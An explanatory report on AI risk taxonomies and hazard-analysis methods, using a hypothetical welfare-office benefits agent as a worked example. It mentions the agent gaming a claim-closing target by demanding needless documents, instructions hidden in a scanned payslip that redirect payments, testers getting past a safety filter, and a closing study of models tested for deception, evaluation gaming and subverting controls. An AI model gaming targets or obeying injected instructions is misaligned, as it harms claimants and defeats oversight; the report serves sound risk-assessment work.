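| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment (18 per cent), followed by an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment (14 per cent).

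These figures describe how people write about AI risk and can't show how often each kind of harm occurs. The coders recorded the cause as the original text presented it and did not try to infer intent.

### Which risks the frameworks leave out

Five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks: discrimination (63 per cent), cyberattacks and weapons (60 per cent), privacy (56 per cent), lack of capability or robustness (56 per cent), and disinformation and surveillance (51 per cent). The least common are AI welfare, at 3 per cent (two frameworks), and multi-agent risks, at 7 per cent. Pollution of the information ecosystem and unequal performance across groups each appear in 16 per cent.

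The figure for multi-agent risks may be too low because the subdomain didn't exist when the team coded the first 43 frameworks. All five frameworks counted as covering these risks were among the last 18 added. TASRA was one of the first 43, and its Type 1 includes the interacting trading algorithms of the Flash Crash, yet the team coded it under four other subdomains and not under multi-agent risks. A new category will look neglected unless someone rechecks the old entries when it is added.

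The shares of risks need similar caution, because they depend on how finely each framework divides its subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 categories, while nine added in December 2025 contributed about 200. A few detailed frameworks can change the percentages considerably. The share of frameworks that mention a subdomain is a better guide to what people tend to leave out.

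When the repository launched in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the best-known finding, that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 per cent of the risks. The leading framework at the time, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), covered 70 per cent of the repository's 23 subdomains, so the missing 30 per cent refers to subdomains rather than individual risks.

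The framework by Gipiškis and colleagues now covers the most subdomains, 20 of 24. It omits unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. But a framework counts as covering a subdomain if it has one entry there, so even a score of 24 would not show that it covered any of them well.

### Why one hierarchy was not enough

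Slattery and colleagues wanted a common frame of reference for AI risks but found it hard to create one with a single taxonomy. Some published frameworks explained how, when or why risks arise, while others listed hazards and harms without exploring their causes. Specific harms often didn't fit the causal categories, and those categories were too broad to be much use alone. The team therefore kept two taxonomies and coded each risk against both where possible.

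Their own figures show the difficulty. This table gives the causes the original authors presented for four subdomains. The remaining entries in each subdomain are "other".

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81% | 6% | 82% | 1% |
| Compromise of privacy | 26% | 60% | 13% | 55% |
| Power centralisation | 69% | 6% | 35% | 33% |
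| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 13% | 39% |

If a builder made "intentional" and "unintentional" the top-level categories, nearly all the fraud entries would go under "intentional". Power centralisation would have to go under both, and almost a third of its entries would have no clear place under either. A type of harm fits under a single cause only if it always comes about in the same way, and most harms don't. The builder would have to repeat those harms in several branches, or put each in one branch and leave out the other ways it comes about.

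Fraud fits neatly partly because it is intentional by definition. The "malicious actors" domain is named for a cause, so the Domain Taxonomy isn't a pure list of harms. Competitive dynamics and lack of transparency are also conditions that could lead to harm. Slattery and colleagues say that the taxonomy covers both hazards and harms, but a builder who wants every entry to be a harm would have to modify it.

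In a top-down taxonomy, the safest approach is to put an entry under a category only if it is an instance of that category, and to record its cause as a separate label. For the chatbot leak, the category would be compromise of privacy, and the labels could record that the chatbot was answering a customer's question and that the shop did not intend the leak.

### Entries that fit two categories or none

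Some entries don't describe a risk, so it helps to check for this before choosing a category. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries because they did not meet their definition of a risk. One was "Governance - Regulation", from a framework that didn't explain how regulation was a risk. Another 136 entries did not give enough information about entity, intent or timing. A company building its own taxonomy can often resolve unclear entries by asking whoever wrote them who would be harmed and how.

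An entry that seems to fit two categories may contain two risks. One entry in the repository describes an AI system that could infringe privacy through the data it collects, how it processes the data or the conclusions it draws. Slattery and colleagues kept this as one entry to preserve the original wording, and they coded its intent as "other". A company doesn't have to preserve that wording, so it could list excessive collection and unwelcome inference separately, which would also help because they need different remedies.

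Some entries describe a single risk that fits two categories. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors. Slattery and colleagues choose the most relevant subdomain. Their definition of "false or misleading information" covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently, so deliberate falsehoods go under malicious actors. Lethal autonomous weapons could kill people by malfunctioning, but the team places them with other weapons because the risk usually comes from a deliberate human decision.

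The chatbot leak needs a similar rule, because it fits "compromise of privacy" but the definition of "security vulnerabilities and attacks" also mentions privacy breaches. A sensible rule would be to file each entry under what the victim loses and add a cross-reference to the weakness that allowed it. The leak would then count once, as a privacy harm, and an engineer looking through the security entries would still find it.

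A scheme can place an item under more than one category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the harm in reported AI incidents, has 13 types of harm and lets one incident count under several. This suits incidents because a single crash can injure someone and destroy property, but it also means that the counts for different types overlap.

An entry that describes a clear risk but fits no category should go on a holding list, which someone reviews regularly for common themes. Weidinger and colleagues' six areas had no good place for the risk that developers racing each other would release unsafe systems. Slattery and colleagues found several entries about this risk and created a subdomain for them. Even a few entries can justify a new subdomain. AI welfare has its own with very few entries, which seems reasonable because the subject is so unlike the others and would have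 been almost impossible to find in an existing category.

Recording "both" separately from "not stated" also helps. The energy that AI systems use is a risk both before and after deployment, so Slattery and colleagues code its timing as "other". They give the same code to an entry that reads only "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", because it doesn't mention timing. An early draft of their taxonomy had separate codes, but they merged the two to keep the scheme simple. As a result, readers can't tell from the published totals how many of the 25 per cent of risks with "other" timing span both stages and how many don't state a timing.

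Even good rules need to be tested by people who didn't write them. A single reviewer coded each risk in the repository and discussed difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested whether independent users would put new risks in the same categories. A builder can run a small version of this test by giving two colleagues the same 50 entries and the written definitions, then adding a sentence or an example to the relevant definition wherever they disagree.

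Records should include the names of categories as well as their numbers. In the *Patterns* paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the repository's website, reverses the two numbers, so a spreadsheet entry of only "4.2" could refer to either category.

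## Using the categories to find unlisted risks

An assessor can also use a taxonomy's categories as places to look for risks that nobody has listed yet. Traditional risk assessment depends less on this kind of search because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes, it assumes that analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance. That assumption suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything.

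Wisakanto and colleagues call their search procedure aspect-oriented hazard analysis. Because nobody can list every hazard, assessors sample hazards around each aspect of the system and its surroundings, using three methods: bottleneck analysis, competence-incompetence analysis and aspect interaction analysis.

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI agent to process benefit claims. Claimants upload forms and documents such as payslips in any of 40 languages. The agent checks them against earnings records, writes case notes, and then approves, queries or refuses each claim. It pays approved claims itself, and caseworkers see only the refusals that claimants appeal. In a pilot, the agent handles 200 claims a day.

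### Bottleneck analysis

Bottleneck analysis has four steps:

1. Choose one aspect and hold all the others fixed.
2. Raise that aspect to the highest level that is plausible for this system, given how people might use or reconfigure it.
3. Look for harms that this makes possible.
4. Find the level at which each harm first becomes possible.

For the aspect "Speed & Scale", the office could consider what would happen if it extended the agent to the whole country, at 40,000 claims a day. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1 claim in 100, all of those claimants appeal, and caseworkers can review 50 appeals a day. The pilot produces 2 appeals a day, but the national system would produce 400. Above 5,000 claims a day, a backlog would grow, and people with valid claims would wait longer and longer for their money. A test of the agent's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the agent is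 as accurate as it was in the pilot. The office also learns that it can expand to 5,000 claims a day before it needs more caseworkers.

Holding everything else fixed is artificial, since a national launch would probably come with some extra staff. But an assessor who assumes the staff will arrive won't notice how much depends on them.

The method is less clear for impact domains, the places where harm occurs, because raising "privacy" to its maximum makes little sense. For these, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors consider what the system could do at its highest plausible capability, and how the harm would grow if people or institutions were more vulnerable. Under "Economic & Opportunities", an assessor might picture a claimant with no savings. The agent reasonably pauses a payment for a week to check a document, and the claimant misses the rent and loses their home.

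The framework's workbook describes nine levels for each capability to help assessors judge what is plausible. For "World Model Richness", a system at level 3 accurately simulates the direct consequences of its own outputs, and one at level 6 models how other intelligent agents might behave. A welfare office can safely ignore level 8, which involves "transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

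### Competence-incompetence analysis

For each aspect, the assessor looks for competence hazards, which come from a system succeeding at something nobody wanted it to do, and incompetence hazards, which come from a system failing at something people wanted it to do.

Wisakanto and colleagues include both kinds of hazard because ordinary evaluation focuses on failures. Measures such as accuracy and robustness show how often a system fails at a defined task, but reveal little about the harm it does when it succeeds. The researchers also expect competence hazards to cause the larger harms. This prediction is plausible for very capable systems, but it isn't based on measurement.

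"Pathfinding", the ability to find a route to a goal, illustrates the difference between the risks from an agent that plans well and one that plans badly. Suppose the office gives the agent a target for closing claims. An agent that plans well might discover that asking for one more document closes many claims, because some claimants give up. It would meet its target, but some people with valid claims would go unpaid. An agent that plans badly would leave difficult claims unresolved, which ordinary testing should detect.

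The obvious hazard of "Multilinguality" is that the agent misreads a claim in a language it handles poorly and refuses it. The more interesting hazard also comes from competence. If the agent works well in all 40 languages, the office may decide that it no longer needs interpreters, and a claimant who needs one to appeal then can't talk to a caseworker.

The two kinds of hazard can combine. An agent might be very good at closing claims but very bad at recognising when a claimant is in crisis, and each trait would do less damage without the other.

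Wisakanto and colleagues concede that every failure could be described as a fault in the system's design or specification. The needless documents meet the agent's target but don't serve the office's purpose, so two assessors could reasonably label them differently. This hardly matters as long as both assessors look for risks from the system succeeding as well as from it failing.

### Aspect interaction analysis

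Some hazards arise only when two aspects occur together, so the assessor considers whether each pair creates a new route to harm, makes an existing one worse, or changes its nature.

The benefits agent can read uploaded images ("Multimodal Engagement") and operate the payment system ("Programmatic Tool Use"). Because it can do both, a fraudster could hide instructions in a scanned payslip that make the agent send money to the wrong account. An agent that could read images but not make payments would at worst write a misleading note.

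A less obvious pair is "Autonomous Data Management" and "Inductive Reasoning". The agent writes case notes and draws conclusions from a claimant's history. If it wrongly suspects a forgery because of a blurred scan, it may record the suspicion and later treat its own note as evidence against the same person. If it kept no notes, the mistake would affect only the first claim.

Three or more aspects can also combine. The hidden instructions are much more dangerous if the agent can change a claimant's bank details, a permission that belongs under "Access Control". Wisakanto and colleagues recommend looking for these combinations in known threats and in new ones that assessors think of. They don't suggest going through every group of three.

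### How many of these hazards were already familiar

A harm can reasonably count as familiar if it fits one of the five most common subjects in the AI Risk Repository's frameworks: discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, privacy, lack of capability or robustness, and disinformation and surveillance. The table shows which of the hazards above meet this test.

| Hazard | Method and aspects | Would a familiar list supply it? |
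|---|---|---|
| Appeals arrive faster than caseworkers can review them | Bottleneck: Speed & Scale | Partly: the wrong refusals, but not the backlog |
| A routine check delays a payment and a claimant loses their home | Bottleneck: Economic & Opportunities | No |
| The agent requests needless documents until claimants give up | Competence: Pathfinding | No |
| The agent misreads claims in some languages | Incompetence: Multilinguality | Yes |
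| The office dismisses its interpreters, and claimants struggle to appeal | Competence: Multilinguality | No |
| Hidden instructions in a payslip redirect a payment | Interaction: Multimodal Engagement and Programmatic Tool Use | Yes |
| A mistaken suspicion counts against a later claim | Interaction: Autonomous Data Management and Inductive Reasoning | Partly: the mistake, but not its persistence |

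An invented case can't show that real assessors would find these hazards. Whether the hazards count as unlisted also depends on whose list is used. Someone who works on AI safety would recognise the needless documents as a system gaming its target. An experienced caseworker might suggest both the documents and the delayed rent without a taxonomy, because offices run entirely by people cause the same problems.

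### Which unknown risks the search can reach

Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks in a matrix by whether assessors are aware of them and whether assessors understand them. This type of matrix is often named after former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

| Kind of risk | Aware? | Understood? | Example for the benefits agent | Can the search reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Errors in some languages, which the pilot measured | Yes, but testing has already found it |
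| Unknown known | No | Yes, perhaps only implicitly | The effect of losing the interpreters | Yes |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | How claimants will change their applications once they learn what the agent looks for | In part: assessors can identify the gap but not fill it |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | None, since naming one would move it to another row | No, except by luck |

Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors can find unknown knowns by filling in the gaps between specific findings about a system, and known unknowns by extending what they already understand. For unknown unknowns, the authors recommend repeating the assessment and allowing a margin for risks that nobody has thought of. They don't claim that their framework, or any current method, can fully deal with such risks.

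Most of the less familiar hazards in the example are unknown knowns. Any interpreter at the office could have explained why claimants need an interpreter to appeal, but nobody had connected that fact with the agent. The procedure is therefore limited by what the people using it know. A team of only software engineers could spend an hour on "Multilinguality" and still think only of translation errors.

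### Choosing what to review

The number of reviews grows quickly. With 50 aspects, an assessor has 100 single-aspect reviews, one for competence and one for incompetence in each aspect. There are also 50 × 49 ÷ 2, or 1,225, pairs to review. At 15 minutes each, the single-aspect and pair reviews would take one person about 331 hours, or more than eight working weeks. There are 19,600 possible groups of three. The full list from PRA for AI has 61 aspects, which make 1,830 pairs.

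Assessors can save time by reviewing the 10 groups that the 61 aspects belong to, which takes only 20 single reviews and 45 pair reviews, or about two days' work. In the protocol that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for a standard assessment, assessors go through the groups with the individual aspects in mind and consider interactions between groups. But 161 of the 1,830 pairs of aspects fall within a single group, so assessors are unlikely to examine them this way. "Access Control" and "Speed & Scale" are one such pair, and assessors should consider them together for an agent that can change bank details and process 40,000 claims a day.

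The alternative is to sample, and Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to start with the threats that seem most severe, drawing on comparable systems and prominent threat models. They set no fixed stopping point, but assessors must record why they think they have looked at enough. This is practical, but choosing threats by prominence may lead assessors back to risks that are already widely discussed.

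A simple rule would reduce this problem:

1. Review all 50 aspects singly, for both competence and incompetence.
2. Pick the 10 aspects that produced the most serious hazards and review all 45 pairs among them.
3. Draw another 45 pairs at random from the remaining 1,180 and review those too.

This takes about 48 hours. The random pairs are a check on the assessors' judgement. If the assessors find serious hazards in them, the choice of 10 aspects was probably poor, and the team should draw more. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, because at 95 per cent confidence, about 6 per cent of the remaining pairs, or roughly 75, could still contain a serious hazard that the team would have recognised. Assessors should agree on the rule before they start, since they may be tempted to stop when the work gets dull.

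### Evidence that structure helps

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether people find more or different hazards with a top-down AI taxonomy than by brainstorming freely. The closest studies compare one structured method with another, or one set of starting examples with another.

Some of the clearest quantitative evidence comes from safety engineering. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three methods used on safety-critical software: fault tree analysis, which works back from a known failure; failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part; and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. STPA looks for control actions that could be unsafe even when no part has broken.

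The participants were 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then counted the safety requirements the groups produced.

| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
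| Failure mode and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The choice of structure made a large difference. STPA produced almost twice as many requirements as fault tree analysis. It also produced 36 per cent more than failure mode and effects analysis while taking 23 per cent longer, so the extra time doesn't obviously explain its lead. Fault trees may have done worst partly because they start from a failure that someone has already thought of.

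This comparison has limitations, though. "All requirements" means those that at least one method produced, so it leaves out any that all three missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their list of requirement types partly on a scheme by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, so the list may have favoured that method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might have got different results.

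More detailed structures may reveal more risks. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, a version of STPA that also examines how developers build a machine-learning system and what its separate functions do. In the paper's own comparison, DeepSTPA identified hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but was more complex and took longer. A fair test of any taxonomy would therefore need to give each method being compared the same amount of time.

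Studies of AI harms have mostly tested software that suggests ideas. In a *Farsight* (2024) experiment, people listed an average of about four more harms with an AI tool than with a written guide, but the harms were not significantly more likely or more severe. The count also included harms that the AI wrote and participants only selected, so it doesn't measure only the harms people came up with on their own. In a study of privacy risks in *Privy* (2025), 24 AI practitioners used either an AI tool or a fixed template. Both versions had a structured workflow, so comparing them can't show what the structure contributed.

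In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested whether the starting examples matter. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams and gave each team a list of risks from AI companions. Five teams received risks that AI practitioners had brainstormed. The other six received the same number of risks from a network of language models, each playing a different person with an interest in the system. Starting from the chatbot, all the teams then repeatedly considered what might happen next.

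Teams with the practitioners' list found an average of 15.6 risks, compared with 21.1 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the entire difference came from later consequences. The study was small and covered only one kind of product. Every team had a list, so the study can't show whether a list is better than none. But it does suggest that the examples in a taxonomy could affect the results as much as its categories do.

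The language models could not replace the practitioners either. Zhou and colleagues compared the practitioners' 244 risks with those from all the automated methods they tried, and found matches for only 108. An assessor who relied on the models alone would have missed more than half of the practitioners' risks.

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used broad categories to search for risks on a much larger scale. Their framework covers an AI agent's technical capabilities, its interactions with people, and its wider effects. They put the framework in a language model prompt, applied the prompt to 2,078 work tasks, and obtained 8,356 risk scenarios. Forty-five workers rated a sample of scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5.

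About 21 per cent of the scenarios concerned the erosion of human capabilities, such as workers losing skills or the ability to oversee an agent. La Malfa and colleagues argue that catalogues of past incidents tend to miss these harms because they develop gradually and there may be no single event to report. At the welfare office, caseworkers who no longer decide ordinary claims might slowly lose the judgement they need to review appeals. The percentage reflects what the model wrote, not how common the problem is. Measuring how much the framework helped would require comparing these scenarios with ones from a similar prompt that left the framework out. A later test with 26 workers measured how easily they could classify risks, not how well they could find them.

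The evidence for PRA for AI itself is weaker. Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts from high-risk industries reviewed it and particularly liked how it breaks down complex scenarios. In their comparison of assessment methods, only probabilistic risk assessment scores "high" for coverage of threats to society, but they gave it that score while proposing a version of the method. When they published the paper, the workbook was in initial user testing and the illustrative case studies were still to come.

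A useful experiment would include a group with the categories but no examples, as well as one with the full taxonomy and one with neither. Judges who did not know which group had proposed each hazard could then remove duplicates and rate the rest.

### How the search can go wrong

The simplest mistake is to fill every box mechanically. PRA for AI includes the aspect "Species Adaptation & Ecosystem", and a conscientious assessor could probably invent a way for a benefits agent to affect it. That would waste time and make the serious entries harder to find. Assessors should be free to write "nothing plausible" with a brief reason, which is more useful to a later reviewer than an empty box.

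An assessor can also fill a hazard table by repeating the same risk under several categories, so the number of rows is a poor measure of how much they have found. Wrong refusals, for example, could appear under "Inductive Reasoning", "Multilinguality" and "Economic & Opportunities" and look like three separate risks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of risks that companies mention in their annual reports, found similar duplication when it let a language model choose its own labels. The model gave 107 different labels to 96 mentions of AI risk, and only eight themes remained after the researchers merged the duplicates by hand.

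Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first, is harder to notice. The PRA for AI workbook gives assessors sample harms for each group of aspects. The mildest competence example for reasoning is a new scam that criminals use a few times to steal about $20 million. An assessor who reads this example before assessing the benefits agent will probably think more about fraud against the office than about an agent that saves the office money at the claimants' expense.

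The results from Zhou and colleagues fit this concern. Teams that started with the practitioners' list found slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 per team compared with 1.0), but they found no risks from failures and limitations of the AI system, while the other teams averaged 3.5. An easy precaution is to have assessors write down their own hazards for each aspect before they see any examples, then use the examples to check for omissions.

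The most serious mistake is to assume that a full table covers every risk. Assessors can overlook a risk that fits one of the categories, and some risks may not clearly fit any. Because PRA for AI has no top-level category for people, an assessor could complete every box for the benefits agent without thinking of the relatives who fill in claims for someone else, or the charities that help with appeals.

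To find affected people, Zhou and colleagues start with a few obvious roles, such as developers, users and regulators, and ask a language model playing each role who else the system affects or depends on. They repeat this with the new roles until no more appear or they reach a set limit. The welfare office could do the same by asking real claimants and caseworkers, and then run the three methods again with the people they name.

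It also helps to test the categories on material that nobody sorted in advance. *The AI Risk Observatory*, which normally uses 10 fixed categories, did this by labelling a sample of annual reports without them. None of the eight themes that emerged needed a new category, which is encouraging. But four of the 10 categories did not occur in the sample, so the test could not validate them. Annual reports also contain only the risks that companies choose to mention.

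Finally, two teams can assess the same system separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them appear in a second. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both use the same taxonomy, they are likely to miss the same hazards, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

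## Turning categories into assessed risks

An assessor can estimate likelihood and severity only for a scenario that specifies what happens, to whom, and over what period. A category such as "harms to privacy" is too broad to estimate because it covers both a shop's chatbot giving out one address and a criminal publishing the shop's whole customer database, and no single probability fits both.

### From an aspect to an impact

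In PRA for AI, assessors turn a category into a scenario by describing a pathway, a chain of causes from a feature of the AI system to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six parts. The table applies these parts to one hazard of the welfare office's benefits agent: after a national launch, appeals arrive faster than caseworkers can review them.

| Part of the pathway | The benefits agent |
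|---|---|
| Source aspect | Speed & Scale |
| Hazard close to the source | The agent refuses claims faster than caseworkers can review appeals |
| Intermediate steps | A backlog grows for months, and people with valid claims go unpaid |
| Propagation operator | Accrual |
| Hazard close to the impact | Claimants can't pay their rent |
| Terminal aspect | Economic & Opportunities |

Propagation operators are ways that harm spreads or grows. One is accrual, where small harms add up to a large one. Another is correlation, where many organisations rely on similar models and fail in the same way, as could happen if every regional welfare office bought the same agent. Assessors can go through the list of operators to find worse versions of a scenario they already have.

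Assessors can build the chain forward from the agent's speed, considering what might follow, or backward from a claimant losing a home, looking for everything that could cause it. Working backward might also turn up payments that the agent paused or sent to the wrong account. Doing both is a good check, because assessors who trace only one of a harm's several causes will underestimate how likely the harm is.

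### Bands for likelihood and severity

Nobody has the data to put an exact probability on most AI scenarios, so assessors using PRA for AI choose a likelihood band. Most bands span a factor of ten, such as "1 in 100 to 1 in 10". Severity has six levels.

| Severity level | Deaths | A comparable event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
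| 3. Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

Each level also has equivalent thresholds for other kinds of harm. Level 1 starts at one death, $10 million in damage, or 300 people out of work for at least a year. These equivalences are value judgements, and an organisation that disagrees with them should change them before assessing risks. The scale starts too high for many ordinary harms. One claimant losing a home doesn't reach level 1, and neither does the shop's leaked address unless it leads to much worse harm.

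The likelihood bands come with everyday examples to help assessors calibrate their judgement, but some examples are in the wrong band. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, yet the table puts it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table also lists a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, although a straight flush is much rarer. An assessor who calibrated against the dice example would place some scenarios two bands too high.

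A standard matrix then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

### An estimate for the benefits agent

All the figures in this estimate are invented. It covers one year and values each lost home at $20,000, so 500 lost homes total $10 million, the minimum for severity level 1.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The office launches the agent nationally without hiring more caseworkers | 30% |
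| If so, the agent wrongly refuses at least 1 claim in 100 | 50% |
| If both happen, at least 500 claimants lose their homes before the office clears the backlog | 20% |
| All three | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% |

A rough calculation helps to judge whether 500 lost homes is plausible. With 400 appeals and 50 reviews a day, as before, the backlog would reach 35,000 after 100 working days. For the total to reach 500, about 1 in 70 of the people waiting would have to lose their homes.

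A probability of 3 per cent falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Combined with severity level 1, this gives a risk level of 4.

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An office that launches without hiring anyone has probably also skimped on testing, so its agent is more likely than most to make mistakes. If the assessor had used the figure for welfare offices in general, 20 per cent, for the second step, the result would have been 1.2 per cent. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and modellers rarely justify this. Checking the assumption soon becomes a lot of work, since a model with 10 parameters has 45 pairs to check.

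In this case the mistake wouldn't change the band, which is one advantage of wide bands. The disadvantage is that the matrix gives level 4 to every severity-1 harm with a probability above 1 in 100, so a launch that was certain to make 500 people lose their homes would get the same level as this one. Whoever makes the decision should therefore see the 3 per cent probability as well as the level.

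The scale also has a gap at the other end. The second-lowest likelihood band stops at 1 in 100 million and the lowest starts at 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion falls in neither. For a globally catastrophic harm, the risk level drops from 6 above the gap to 0 below it.

### Recording the assumptions

Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to write down the assumptions behind each estimate, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result depends on the critical assumptions. For the benefits agent, the record would include the 50 appeals a day and the $20,000 per home.

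Suppose the office promises to hire caseworkers before the launch, and the assessor lowers the first probability from 30 to 2 per cent. The total falls to 0.2 per cent and the risk level to 3. Anyone who reads the record later can see that the lower level depends on a promise, and can check whether the office kept it.

Test results can support individual steps in a pathway. In one of the paper's examples, testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts. An assessor shouldn't simply copy this number into the pathway, because real attackers may be more persistent than the testers or face different safeguards. Evidence can also lower an estimate. For example, if the agent couldn't refuse a claim without a caseworker's approval, it couldn't produce refusals faster than caseworkers could read them.

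When a team assesses a risk, its members make their estimates separately and then discuss any large differences. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest well-argued estimate. This guards against underestimating the risk, but larger teams will tend to produce higher estimates because they are more likely to include someone who is worried.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them. They also warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results. Writing down the assumptions makes such distortions easier to find, if someone without the same incentives reads them.

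### The report card

The PRA for AI report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario for each group of aspects, with separate columns for single aspects, interactions between aspects, and versions that include propagation operators. It also gives the highest risk level in the whole assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to report maximums so that mild scenarios would not dilute severe ones.

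The workbook also produces a matrix that counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log of every scenario with the reasoning behind it. Assessors can also regroup the scenarios under six kinds of damage to society, such as governance breakdown or the failure of critical infrastructure.

Because PRA for AI lets categories overlap, assessors may enter the same scenario several times. The duplicates don't affect the maximum, but each adds one to the count in the matrix, so a reader could mistake one risk for several.

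Thoroughness also affects the maximum. If two teams assess the same system, the one that examines 200 scenarios will usually find a worse one than the team that examines 20, so a more careful developer could get a worse report card. The card records which protocol the assessors followed. A comparison between two systems is fair only if their assessments were about equally thorough.

### An audit that ends in a grade

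An audit can replace some of the guesswork by testing how a system behaves. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) trace one risk from its place in a taxonomy to a grade. All three work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

Their taxonomy has 10 categories and 70 active subcategories. To decide how far to subdivide, they use a practical rule that others could adopt: they split a risk that needs two different testing methods, and merge two risks that they would always test together.

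They also separate each risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can come about. For leaks of personal data, the version of the taxonomy behind the example listed three:

- **Disclosure:** the model reveals personal data that someone gave it during use.
- **Memorisation:** the model reveals personal data from its training.
- **Cross-customer contamination:** data from one customer's use of a shared system reaches another customer.

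Eticas had tests only for disclosure and memorisation. It kept the third mechanism in the record with a blank entry, so a client can see that nobody has tested it.

The example follows disclosure, using email addresses. Three tests put increasing pressure on the model to reveal them.

| Pressure to disclose | Share of trials with a disclosure | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
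| Moderate | 51% | 4 |
| Strong | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity determines the grade, on a scale from A to E, so the model gets an E. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because two of the three tests scored at least 3.

The disclosure rates are for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4 from 2023, and come from DecodingTrust, a benchmark published that year. Eticas applied its own scale to the published results. The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how current models behave.

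The severity scale involves judgement too. For disclosure, a rate of 60 per cent or more counts as severity 5, but for memorisation 30 per cent is enough. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by saying that in a disclosure the user entered the data and has some awareness of the exposure, whereas nobody expects a model to repeat personal data from its training. This reasoning doesn't fit the shop's chatbot, which takes addresses from the shop's records, so a customer whose address leaks may not know the chatbot exists. With the 30 per cent threshold, the middle test would also score 5.

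A result of 0 per cent is stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. If a model leaks nothing in 300 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate would matter to a shop with thousands of conversations a day.

The privacy category's E in this example is also based on only one subcategory, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that a full audit would test the others before treating the grade as representative. "Severity" here means how badly the model did in a test. It doesn't include how often anyone would pressure the model in this way, or what would happen to the people whose data leaked.

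An assessor using PRA for AI could treat the 84 per cent as evidence for one step of a pathway, the chance of a leak once someone has applied strong pressure. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involved such pressure and the model leaked at the same rate as in the test, 100,000 conversations would produce about 84 leaks. The assessor would still need to estimate the harm from each leak.

### Generating tests from categories

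A taxonomy can also help to produce the tests. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) begins with ways a language model might reason its way into pursuing its own objectives against its users' wishes. It groups these into seven categories, including deception, gaming evaluations and subverting controls, and divides those into 20 subcategories.

The Amazon researchers matched each category with types of situation that might bring out the behaviour, such as games with hidden information or long-term planning. Language models then wrote scenarios for each match, rejected any that were unrealistic or too similar to earlier ones, and wrote a scoring checklist for each scenario. The team ran the resulting 1,052 scenarios on 11 openly available models.

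A scenario counts as a detection if the model scores above 0.3 out of 1 on the weighted checklist. Detection rates ranged from 14.45 per cent for GLM-5 to 72.72 per cent for Qwen3-235B.

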